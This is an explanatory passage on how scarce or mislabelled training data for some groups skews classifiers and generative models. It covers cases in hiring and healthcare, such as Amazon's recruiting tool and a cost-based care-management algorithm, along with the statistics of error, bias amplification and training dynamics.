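# Underrepresentation in Training Data: How Generative Models Reinforce Majority Patterns in Hiring and Healthcare

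## What underrepresentation in training data is, and what it is not

A group of people is underrepresented in training data when its share or number of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns is too small relative to a stated reference, such as the population, the applicants for a job or the patients a hospital serves. For example, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) report in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that 86% of the images in Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of photographs of skin conditions used to train and test diagnostic models, show light skin.

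Scarcity of this kind is the most familiar explanation for a model that serves a group badly. Influential laws and technical standards, including the European Union's AI Act, treat the make-up of the training data as central to preventing discrimination. The explanation is often right, but people also use it when the data had enough examples of the group and was flawed in some other way. In those cases, the usual remedy of collecting more examples of the group does little or makes matters worse.

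### Learning a distribution and learning a label

A generative model learns a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each thing the model could produce, and uses it to produce new text, images or other data. A language model learns a probability for every possible next word, given the words so far. During training, a program hides the next word of a real passage, checks the probability the model gave that word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word slightly more probable. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

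Suppose the training text contains 1,000 sentences that begin "The engineer picked up", and that 800 continue with "his" and 200 with "her". Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. If p is the probability of "his", the average penalty is −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.8. So the model learns the proportion in the text, though nobody wrote a rule about engineers. To generate text, the program draws a word from the model's distribution, appends it and repeats. Image generators work differently, but they also learn which pictures are probable for a given caption.

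A classifier has the narrower job of assigning a label to an input, such as "pneumonia" or "none" to an X-ray, or "invite" or "reject" to a résumé. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) write its aim as minimising E[J(f(x), y)], where J is a penalty for the gap between the model's answer f(x) and the recorded label y, and E is the average over the training examples. Every example counts equally in that average, so a group with few examples has little effect on the result, which is one source of unequal error rates.

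Classifiers and generative models can fail a group in different ways. A classifier that misses a tumour is wrong about a real patient. When a generative model is asked to invent a chief executive, there is no real person for the output to misdescribe. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single invented character can be an error, which leaves only the pattern across many outputs to judge.

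The evidence on hiring and healthcare covers both generative models and classifiers, and the two categories overlap. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) used generative language models as classifiers by giving them real job advertisements and asking which of two equally qualified candidates, Mr. X or Ms. X, should get an interview. Many systems that read scans or score patients are not generative, so a finding about one of them may not apply to a chatbot.

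### Four kinds of scarcity

"Too few examples" can mean a small share of the data, a small number of examples, little variety among them, or a shortage within one context. These problems often occur together, but they need different fixes.

A group's share of the data is different from its number of records. *Representation Debiasing of Generated Data Involving Domain Experts* (2024) uses a separate measure for each. The representation rate is a group's count divided by the count of the largest group, so if a dataset has 2,000 women's résumés and 8,000 men's, the rate for women is 0.25. Data coverage is a minimum count that every group must reach. In the paper's example, the minimum is 150, and applicants with a high-school degree fall short with 100 records. A group can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. 1% of a million scans is 10,000 scans, which may be plenty, while 40% of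 a hundred scans is only 40. Collecting ten times as much data in the same way multiplies each group's count by ten but doesn't change its share.

A group can be small in a dataset even when the sampling is sound. As Suresh and Guttag point out, a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of a perfect random sample, and the model may still be less reliable for it. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods for finding and repairing such gaps, gives the example of pregnant people in a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 60. They may be 5% of the target population, and pregnant people over 40 will be fewer still. Each further division of a group shrinks the count, so a dataset with plenty of records for each sex and each age group can have almost none for some combinations of the two.

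Variety is harder to measure than sample size. Ten thousand photographs of dark skin, all taken at one clinic with the same camera and lighting, would meet most thresholds for sample size but omit much of what a dermatologist sees. In *Position*, a paper on how large general-purpose models treat marginalised communities, Farnadi, Havaei and Rostamzadeh (2024) distinguish sample size from two other difficulties: the group's data may follow a different pattern from the majority's, and the group may itself be diverse, for example in language or custom. Adding more examples from the same source does not solve either problem.

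Scarcity within a context matters most for generation. Women might make up half of the people in a collection of captioned photographs (P(woman) = 0.5) but only 15% of those captioned "engineer" (P(woman | engineer) = 0.15). A prompt selects a context, so the model draws on the conditional share, however many women the collection contains overall. The feature or association most common in the training data for a given context is its majority pattern; in this example, the pattern is that engineers are men. ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs, has a similar imbalance in geography. About 45% of its images come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. It includes pictures of bridegrooms, but a model trained on it recognises bridegrooms from Pakistan or India less well than those from North America and Western Europe.

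Suresh and Guttag, like Shahbazi and colleagues, define "representation bias" as underrepresentation that leads the model to generalise poorly for the group. This definition combines a cause with its effect. Experiments must test whether a shortage of data harms the model, so "underrepresentation" is better used to describe only the state of the data.

### Small compared with what?

No count is too small in itself. Zheng and colleagues asked each of six leading language models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times over. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women are 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and an equal split between two categories would be 50%. Measured against any of these, women are overrepresented in the output, though by much more against the first. Had a model produced 40% women, it would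 have overshot the workforce and undershot the population, and the verdict would have turned on the choice of reference alone. (The result is also a warning against guessing the training data from the output. It is hard to believe that women are four-fifths of the chief executives in the text these models learned from.)

The choice of target also matters on a larger scale. Zheng and colleagues collected 51,840 outputs covering 12 places and six roles, and scored their distance from each place's resident population on a scale from 0 to 1. When they rescored the same outputs against an equal split among categories, the scores moved by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, depending on the model. The two targets are nearly the same for gender but can be far apart for religion or ethnicity, where groups differ greatly in size.

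Whether training data underrepresent a group also depends on the reference population. If women are 20% of a country's engineers and 20% of the engineers in a dataset, the dataset represents the profession faithfully but underrepresents women relative to the adult population. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a paper on detecting skin cancer, finds three senses of "representative sample" in use: a sample whose frequencies mirror the population's, a sample that captures every relevant subgroup adequately even if this takes deliberate oversampling, and a sample that suits the question at hand. For a diagnostic tool, the natural reference is the patients it will serve, but mirroring them may not be enough, since the model needs enough cases from a rare group to learn from. The reference also changes when the tool is used in a different place or time. In Suresh and Guttag's example, data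 that represent Boston well may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later.

### Wrong answers and wrong questions

Suresh and Guttag tell a story about an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her co-worker has a model that predicts whether job candidates are suitable, trained on ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. It rarely rates women as suitable, and adding many more women's records doesn't change that. The smile detector lacked examples of women, but the job model had learned from skewed ratings, and the new records carried the same skew.

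Biased labels are training answers that are distorted against a group, whatever the group's share of the data. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) gives a formal test. Let Y* be the truth the developer wants, Ỹ the recorded label and G the group. The labels are biased if they match the truth more often for some groups than for others, or formally, if P(Y* = Ỹ | G = g₀) ≠ P(Y* = Ỹ | G ≠ g₀) for some group g₀. The dataset alone is not enough to establish this, because it does not contain Y*. Pulse oximeters, which clip on to estimate blood oxygen, are an example. In one study they missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A model trained on their readings learns the same errors, and adding more readings from Black patients adds more errors.

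A badly chosen target differs from a biased label in that the record may be accurate but measure the wrong thing, such as a student's grade average instead of success at college. Li and colleagues call this a construct gap and count it as one form of label bias. The two are worth separating because better measurement or fairer judges can correct a biased label, but a bad target has to be replaced. Two well-known cases show how hard it can be to tell these problems apart.

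### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs to score job applicants from one to five stars, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources familiar with the work. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and places, and trained each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. These résumés had been sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 Amazon had noticed that the system did not rate men and women evenly for technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon made the system neutral to the terms it had found,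 but had no guarantee that other terms would not bias it, and disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

Writers often cite this as the standard case of scarcity. Whether more women's résumés, labelled in the same way, would have removed the gap depends on what the models learned to predict, which Dastin's sources did not spell out.

Suppose a firm received equally good résumés from 9,000 men and 1,000 women and hired 10% of each group, or 900 men and 100 women. A classifier trained on all 10,000 résumés to predict who was hired would find no difference between the sexes, because both were hired at the same rate. But a program that scores résumés by their similarity to those of past hires would mark down features typical of women, because 90% of those hires were men. Adding 8,000 résumés from women, hired at the same rate, would even out the similarity scores, because the disparity came from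 the shortage of women's résumés.

Now suppose the firm had hired one man in ten but only one woman in twenty. The classifier learns that women are half as likely to be hired. Adding another 8,000 women's résumés, judged the same way, makes the estimate more precise but leaves the women's hiring rate at one in twenty. The likeness score improves but does not fully recover, because men still make up two-thirds of the hires.

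In the American Civil Liberties Union article *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman takes the first view, arguing that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training set is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. That fits the reported details but does not exclude the second explanation, and a decade of hiring in a male-dominated industry probably included skewed decisions. Adding more women's résumés to the training set would probably have helped somewhat, but nothing in the public record shows that it would have closed the gap.

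The case is also weaker evidence of harm than its fame suggests. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon replied that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, with results close to random, which the sources gave as another reason for shutting it down.

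### The care-management algorithm

The second case is far better documented. Many US health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to choose the patients. Software of this kind scores roughly 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, October 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such algorithm's scores and the medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. When the researchers simulated a selection without this difference, the Black share of patients automatically identified rose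 from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The developers had excluded race from the inputs, but the software was still biased because it predicted what a patient would cost in the coming year, as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, for reasons that include poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors. The software's cost forecasts were sound, since Black and white patients with equal scores went on to cost about the same. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

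Adding more Black patients to the training data, with cost still the label, would therefore not have removed the gap. The model would have learned more precisely that Black patients cost less. Obermeyer and colleagues came close to testing this directly when they trained new models on the same patients, without race as an input, and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

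The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with equal scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This skew affected real decisions about care, and scarcity of data had little or nothing to do with it.

### Removing a group and corrupting its labels

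Ceccon and colleagues compared the two faults by altering the training data in seven public datasets and leaving the test data unchanged. In one arm, they deleted increasing shares of the disadvantaged group, up to all of it. In the other, they kept the group but changed some of its positive labels to negative, so that a sick woman, for instance, was labeled healthy. The table shows the resulting gap in the share of actual positive cases that the model catches, advantaged group minus disadvantaged group.

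| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Undamaged | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin conditions, dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| High income, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Employment, non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing every woman from the X-ray training set did less damage than mislabelling a fifth of the sick women. Wrong labels did the most harm where there were strong proxies, which are inputs that correlate with group membership, such as the verbs on Amazon's résumés. A proxy lets the model apply a distorted pattern to one group only. In most of the datasets, when 20% of the labels were flipped, leaving the group out gave a gap no larger than including it. Li and colleagues likewise found that collecting more data with biased labels can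 make the bias worse.

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field overemphasises underrepresentation. That seems fair for these datasets, but the experiment has limits. Dark skin made up only 14% of the skin images to begin with, so there was little to remove, and reducing that share to zero cannot show what raising it to 50% would do. Deleting a group and flipping its labels are also different kinds of change, so their effects can't be compared directly. Every model in the experiment was a classifier, so the results don't show whom a generative model would depict.

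### The measures

Five measures recur in the evidence.

- Selection rate = people selected from a group ÷ people from that group who applied.
- Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group.
- Underdiagnosis rate = ill patients in a group whom the model declares healthy ÷ all ill patients in that group.
- Worst-group accuracy = the lowest accuracy the model reaches on any one group.
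- Bias amplification = the majority's share of the output − its share of the matching training examples, when this is above zero.

The impact ratio comes from US employment practice. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule, no group's acceptance rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. A 2020 article by Kusner and Loftus, reprinted in the NYU course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, gives the example that if women have the highest offer rate, at 25%, at least 20% of men should get offers. Hiring audits often report the callback gap instead, the difference between two groups' rates in percentage points. The two measures can disagree about which disparity is larger. Rates of 2% and 1% give a gap of one point and a ratio of 0.5, while rates of 60% and 50% give a gap of ten points and a ratio of 0.83.

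Worst-group accuracy shows poor performance on small groups that an average can hide. If a model is right for 96% of majority patients and 60% of minority patients, and the minority makes up 5% of all patients, its overall accuracy is still 94.2%. The underdiagnosis rate is one minus the share of ill patients the model detects, so the X-ray row of the table also shows how much more often the models missed illness in women than in men. This rate is reliable only if the record of who was ill is reliable. If the test labels carry the same bias as the training labels, the rate can show no disparity even when one exists, just as the care-management software looked fair when checked against cost.

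Generative models can amplify a bias in their training data as well as reproduce it. If 70% of the engineers in the training images are men, a model whose generated engineers are 70% men has reproduced the skew, while one whose generated engineers are 95% men has amplified it by 25 percentage points. Measuring bias amplification requires knowing what was in the training data, which the makers of commercial models seldom disclose.

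### The argument in four steps

The argument that scarce data is to blame, and that more balanced data would help, depends on four linked claims. People tend to make them together, but each needs its own evidence, and a study that establishes one may provide no evidence for the next.

1. The group is scarce in the training data. This requires a count, a stated reference and a statement of which kind of scarcity is meant.
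2. Scarcity skews the model, making it less accurate for the group or less likely to depict it. The evidence has to separate scarcity from biased labels and badly chosen targets, ideally by changing the number of examples and nothing else.
3. The skew reaches decisions about jobs and diagnoses. A skewed score in a laboratory is not yet a lost interview or a missed illness, since the people who use the model may ignore it, correct it or lean on it.
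4. Rebalancing removes the skew. Rebalancing means changing how often, or with what weight, training uses each group's examples, and the test is whether the gap closes in the decisions themselves without a new one opening elsewhere.

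## Why models make more errors on groups with few examples

Having few examples of a group can make a model less accurate for that group, which is the second of the four claims. This happens in more than one way, and the remedies differ. The evidence comes mostly from classifiers that researchers tested on stored data, so it is relevant to that claim but doesn't show whether any applicant or patient was harmed.

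### One number for two groups

Suppose a hospital wants a program to predict how much of a drug a patient needs. Its records cover 900 patients from a majority group, who all need 10 milligrams, and 100 from a minority group, who all need 20. The program must choose a single number, θ, and predict it for everyone. If training penalises the square of the error, it minimises

L(θ) = [900(θ − 10)² + 100(θ − 20)²] / 1,000,

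which is lowest at the average of the records, θ = 11. The prediction is off by 1 milligram for majority patients and by 9 for minority patients.

The errors arise because the groups need different doses and the program has to use one number for both. They don't come from biased labels or a badly chosen target, since every record here is correct and the dose is the right thing to predict. The sizes of the groups determine how large each group's error is. With 500 patients in each, the program would choose 15 and be off by 5 for everyone. If training penalised the absolute error instead of the squared error, the best single number would be 10, and the minority would have no influence on it until it made up half of the records.

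Collecting ten times as many records in the same way gives 9,000 majority and 1,000 minority patients, and the answer is still 11. Adding 800 minority patients to the original data instead moves the answer to 15, which cuts the minority's error from 9 to 5 but raises the majority's from 1 to 5. If nine in ten of the hospital's patients still come from the majority, the average squared error rises from 9 to 25.

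### One number for each group

If the program also received group membership as an input, it could fit one number per group. It would choose 10 and 20 and make no errors, even with only one minority patient. Scarcity matters again once patients within a group vary. If individual needs vary around the group's average with a standard deviation of 6 milligrams, the average of n patients typically misses the group's true average by 6/√n, which is 0.2 for the majority and 0.6 for the minority. The minority's error is three times as large because it has a ninth as many patients. Another 800 minority records would reduce it to 0.2 without making the majority's estimate less accurate.

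A model can make worse predictions for a small group because it applies one rule to groups that need different ones. Fixing this requires a more flexible model or an input that distinguishes the groups. Predictions can also be worse because the model has too few examples to learn the group's own rule, which more data from the group fixes.

Real models estimate far more than one number, so sampling error can matter even though 0.6 is small compared with 9. In this example, a linear model with d coefficients has a squared sampling error of roughly 36d/n. With ten coefficients, that is 0.4 for the majority and about 4 for the minority.

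A separate rule for each group can be less accurate than a shared one. If the minority's true average were 10.3 instead of 20, a shared number would typically miss it by about 0.33, while a number fitted to the 100 minority patients alone would miss it by 0.6. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) found the same trade-off in real data. When they fitted a separate classifier for each group, both groups' error rates rose because each classifier learned from fewer people.

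### Bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues split a group's expected error into three parts. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data. Bias (B) is the loss from the gap between the model's typical prediction and the best possible one. Variance (V) is the loss from the scatter of individual predictions around the typical one. Noise (N) is the error that even the best possible prediction would make, because the inputs do not settle the answer. "Bias" in this sense is a statistical term and has nothing to do with prejudice or with biased labels. For groups 0 and 1, the gap in error is

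Γ = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

In the drug example, with squared error and a standard deviation of 6, the parts are as follows.

| Group and rule | Bias | Variance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, shared number | 1 | 0.04 | 36 | 37.04 |
| Minority, shared number | 81 | 0.04 | 36 | 117.04 |
| Majority, own number | 0 | 0.04 | 36 | 36.04 |
| Minority, own number | 0 | 0.36 | 36 | 36.36 |

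Doubling everyone's records halves the variance column and leaves the other two alone. A difference in bias calls for a different model. A difference in noise calls for new measurements, such as a blood test that explains why some patients need more of the drug. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can equalise their errors without new information, short of making someone's predictions worse than they need to be. (For yes-or-no predictions the sums are a little odder. Variance counts as negative wherever the typical prediction is wrong, since scatter then makes some predictions right.)

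They tried this on three problems. The first was to predict from US census records who earns more than $50,000. The model missed a larger share of high earners among women than among men. This gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000, even though the mix of men and women stayed the same. The fitted curve implied that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. The second problem was to predict the ratings of book reviews, and the estimates suggested that more reviews from the less represented author gender might remove the gap entirely.

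In the third result, a group's share of the data did not predict its error rate. A model predicted which of 25,879 intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using notes from their first 48 hours. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only 3.4% of the data, compared with 70.8% for White patients. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%), yet the model's error rates for them were very different.

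The method also relies on the recorded answers being correct, so it would have revealed little wrong with the care-management software that predicted cost instead of illness.

### How error falls as a group's data grows

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, put the number of examples into the formula directly. They model the error for group g as

error ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g.

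Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups. Only more data from the group reduces the first term, while more data from any group reduces the second. The last term, δ_g, is the error that remains however much data is added. The exponents p and q set how quickly the first two terms shrink.

In a variant of the drug example, weight and age affect the dose in the same way in both groups, but each group has its own starting dose. Records from both groups help to estimate the shared effects, so the error in those effects (the second term) shrinks as n grows. Only minority records help to estimate the minority's starting dose, so that error (the first term) shrinks as n_g grows. The hospital should collect minority records if the first term is larger, but can use records from either group if the second is.

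The law also gives the mix of records that minimizes the average patient's squared sampling error when the total number of records is fixed. If the groups have equal σ_g, each group's share of the records should be proportional to γ_g^(1/(p+1)), where γ_g is its share of the population. In the drug example, p = 1, so the ratio is √0.9 to √0.1, or three to one, and the hospital should collect 750 majority and 250 minority records. Compared with a mix of 900 and 100, this lowers the average squared sampling error from 0.072 to 0.058, even with no special weight on fairness, because removing 150 majority records raises the majority's error only slightly while adding 150 minority records greatly reduces the minority's.

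The law fits the broad trends in real data, with very different exponents. For photographs of animals and vehicles, the own-group exponents were 0.47 and 0.54, so halving that part of the error takes about four times as many examples from the group. For photographs of skin lesions, the exponent for patients aged 55 and over was 0.20, so halving it takes 32 times as many. In the fit for these older patients, the total number of images had almost no effect, so images of younger people helped them little. The younger group did benefit from a larger total.

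These fits are poor guides to how much data to collect. Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to choose the mix for a new collection of 40,000, and repeated this with ten different pilot samples. The recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%. Extra data can also reduce accuracy, which the formula cannot represent. One source supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 skin images, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving out that source raised a standard accuracy score on images from the other sources from 0.890 to 0.905. The score is the chance that the model ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one.

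### Groups that gain little from their own data

A group's share of the training data sometimes makes no difference to a model's accuracy on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) kept the number of training examples fixed and varied one group's share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. They divided medical images and online comments into groups in many ways, including by sex, ethnicity, age and image source. Estimated from fitted slopes, the gain in a group's accuracy when its share rose from 0 to 100% ranged from 0 to 14 percentage points. Groups that were rare in the model's earlier training did not reliably gain more, nor did groups on which the model initially performed poorly.

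The paper's explanation concerns the network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from an input before its last layer produces a decision. If ill patients from two groups get similar representations, and healthy patients do too, a rule learned from one group works for the other. The distance between the groups' representations ranges from 0 (they are distributed identically) to 1 (they do not overlap). If this distance is at most ε, changing the mix of groups changes a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. In the drug example, a small distance corresponds to the case where both groups need 10 milligrams, so the number of patients from each group does not matter.

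Differences between cameras, scanners or views usually produced more distance than differences between demographic groups. Consistent with this, balancing by sex or race did little in a test with two large chest X-ray models. These results are evidence against routinely collecting data by demographic quota. But the main experiments varied only the last stage of training, after the model had already learned from a random sample that included the group. When the researchers retrained whole networks, the effects were up to ten times as strong, so the main experiments probably understate the harm to a group that is missing from the start.

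### Why training reaches the majority first

A model with enough examples and flexibility can still perform poorly on a minority group because its training stopped too soon. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues, 2025) analyses how this happens under gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. Gradient descent changes the model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the penalty fastest.

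The total penalty is L = L₁ + L₀, where L₁ comes from the majority's examples and L₀ from the minority's. The "stereotypical" predictor uses the parameters that minimise L₁ alone, which are what training would produce if the data had no minority examples. The "representative" predictor uses the parameters that minimise L. In the drug example with a shared number, that number is 10 for the stereotypical predictor and 11 for the representative one.

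The first result is that the two lie close together when the data are lopsided. For linear regression, the distance between them is at most

2 × [ρ_max(n₀S₀) / ρ_min(n₁S₁)] × (1 + D),

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the minority and the majority, S₀ and S₁ describe how much each group's inputs vary, and D is the distance between the rules that would suit each group best. ρ_max picks out the direction in which the minority varies most, and ρ_min the direction in which the majority varies least. The drug example has no inputs that vary, so S₀ and S₁ are both 1 and the bound is 2 × (100/900) × 11, or about 2.4. The true distance is 1. The bound is tightest for a minority that is both small and uniform, such as a few photographs of dark skin from a single clinic. A small distance between parameters does not mean that the two predictors treat the minority alike. In a large network, a slight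 change in the parameters can be the difference between recognising a group and ignoring it.

The second result is that a step that lowers the total penalty also lowers the majority's penalty, except in small regions around the stereotypical predictors. If the drug program starts at 0, each step up to 10 reduces the error for both groups, as it would if the program trained on the majority alone. Only the steps between 10 and 11 reduce the minority's error while increasing the majority's.

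The third result is a minimum training time. If training starts at distance A from the representative predictor and passes through the stereotypical one, which is at distance G from the representative predictor, reaching the stereotypical predictor takes at least log(A/G)/ρ_max(S), where S describes the variation in all the inputs together. Reducing the remaining distance from G to εG takes at least another log(1/ε)/ρ_max(S). In the drug example, training takes exactly these minimum times. The program goes from 0 to 10 milligrams in log 11, or 2.4 units of time. Covering 99% of the last milligram takes nearly twice as long, log 100 or 4.6 units, because the steps get smaller as the penalty flattens out.

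The bound on extra time applies only to what Bachoc and colleagues call an "unlucky" path, one that runs through the stereotypical predictor. A model with a single number to fit must pass through that predictor if it starts from below, but a network with millions of parameters can avoid it. The extra time in the formula also doesn't depend on how small the minority is. Imbalance causes harm by bringing the two predictors so close that a developer who watches only the total penalty sees no reason to continue training.

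The experiments still suggest that the delay is real. In one, the researchers trained an image network on trucks alone and then on trucks and cars, with cars making up about 3% of the images. The second stage took an average of 469 passes through the data and changed the parameters by only 0.6% of their overall size. In another, they cut one class in a ten-class photograph collection from 5,000 images to fewer and trained in the ordinary way. The table shows the extra training the small class needed to reach 90% accuracy, as a percentage of the time the model took to reach 90% overall.

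| Network (parameters) | 50 images | 500 images | 1,500 images | 4,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (0.5 million) | 450% | 275% | 166% | 0% |
| ResNet18 (11 million) | 292% | 164% | 113% | 0% |
| ResNet101 (42 million) | 145% | 90% | 64% | 0% |

When the small class had only 50 images, ResNet18 got almost none of that class right for about the first 60 passes through the training data. On census data, high-income women made up 3% of the training set, and models needed 416% extra training time to learn that group. Larger networks needed less extra training, which fits the paper's advice to use bigger models and train them for longer.

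All these accuracies are for the training examples, so they show how long a model takes to fit scarce examples but are weak evidence of how well it serves new people. The experiments also do not separate the effect of a rare label from that of a rare group, because the "minority" is a whole class in the photographs and women with one particular label in the census data.

Other work finds the same delay but suggests that it depends on the data and the training method. In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026), accuracy on the rare class typically fell to zero early in training and recovered only after the model had learned the common class. But on one dataset, with 110 common examples for every rare one, the model learned both equally well. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) reports a similar lag for handwritten digits, and giving the rare digits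 more weight largely removed it. Bachoc and colleagues used plain gradient descent, whereas developers of language models usually use Adam, which rescales each step. According to the theory in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026), methods of that type can slow down much less than gradient descent as the imbalance grows.

Longer training does not always narrow the gap in error between groups either. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compares one linear model trained on two groups with separate linear models trained on each. In theory, the shared model can have a wider gap than the separate models, even when the groups are equal in size, and stopping training early can sometimes prevent this. A developer would have to track each group's error during training to know whether to train longer or stop early.

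### Group membership as a shortcut

Telling the program which group a patient belonged to solved the problem in the drug example, but the same information can also create a problem. In a hypothetical group of 500 men and 500 women, 80% of the men and 20% of the women have a disease. Their scans show the disease faintly and their sex clearly. The rule "men are ill and women are healthy" is right for 80% of these patients, but it misses all 100 ill women, an underdiagnosis rate of 100%, and none of the ill men.

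Researchers call such a rule a shortcut, because it replaces evidence about the patient with something that is only correlated with the answer. Women are underrepresented among the ill patients in this dataset (100 of 500) but not in the dataset as a whole, so this is scarcity within a context. Deleting the "sex" field from the records would not help, because the model can infer sex from the scan.

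Shortcuts do the most damage early in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives how the first training steps depend on the strength of the genuine signal (β_c), the strength of the shortcut (β_s), and the share of examples in which the shortcut gives the right answer (α). These steps move the model towards the correct answer in proportion to β_c + β_s(2α − 1) where the shortcut is right, and β_c − β_s(2α − 1) where it is wrong. If α is 0.8, the second expression is negative whenever the shortcut is more than about 1.7 times as strong as the genuine signal, and the first steps then make the model more confident that the ill women are healthy.

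### Amplification in early classifiers

A model that follows the shortcut also exaggerates the pattern in its data. In the records, 80% of men and 20% of women are ill, but the model predicts that all of the men and none of the women are. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) found a milder form of this in a model that labelled photographs with an activity and the person doing it. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training photographs but 16% in the model's predictions for new ones. Women's share rose from 67% to 84%, a bias amplification of 17 percentage points.

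Cooking was an extreme case. Amplification averaged 5.0 points across activities, and 3.6 points for a second model that labelled objects. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, and it tended to be larger where more than 70% of the training photographs showed the same sex.

A model can amplify an imbalance without learning a shortcut or being badly trained. If two-thirds of cooks are women and the photographs are too blurred to show a cook's sex, a classifier that always gives the most probable answer will label every cook a woman. It will also be right more often than one that guesses "woman" two-thirds of the time. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) proves the stronger result that, when the inputs separate two labels poorly, even the best possible classifier can predict one of them almost always, although the data is split almost evenly between them.

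*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) examines when amplification occurs. The researchers sorted ordinary images into two labels and created artificial groups by inverting some of them, a change that a network detects easily. In one experiment they inverted 20% of the images with one label and 80% of those with the other, as in the disease example. Amplification was highest early in training, when the network was accurate on images that had the usual label for their group and very inaccurate on the rest. It declined as the network learned to recognise the objects themselves. When the researchers made the label easy to detect and the group hard, the network at first understated the association between them.

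They then blended two pictures into each image, one showing the group and one the label, and varied how visible each was. Amplification appeared mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the label, and it was absent when group and label were unrelated in the data. It was higher in very small networks, which could learn only the easier feature, and rose again in very large ones. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. It was also lower with very small training sets, probably because the network then performed too poorly to learn the association.

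These tasks used two labels and artificial groups, so the conditions may not apply to faces, résumés or text. Low amplification also does little to guarantee accurate predictions for individuals. If 80% of the men and 20% of the women in the data were ill, a model that labeled the same shares ill would show no amplification, but it could still have picked the wrong men and women.

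## How a majority in the data becomes the default output

A generative model can learn the proportions in its training data correctly and still depict the same group almost every time. The program that turns the model's probabilities into words or pictures can favour the most likely result, and later training can reward some results over others. Either can turn a modest majority into a near-universal default. This bears on one version of the second of the four claims, that a scarce group appears even less often in the output than in the data. The evidence comes from invented people and pictures, so it does not show whether employers or doctors act on such output.

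### From a probability to an output

Suppose a language model has learned that the next word in a sentence about an engineer is "his" with probability 0.7 and "her" with probability 0.3, as in its training text. If the program that chooses the word draws at random with those probabilities, about 700 of 1,000 stories will be about men, the same skew as in the data.

Most programs have a setting called temperature, T, which changes the probabilities before the draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

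p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(z)^(1/T), with the sum running over all possible words z.

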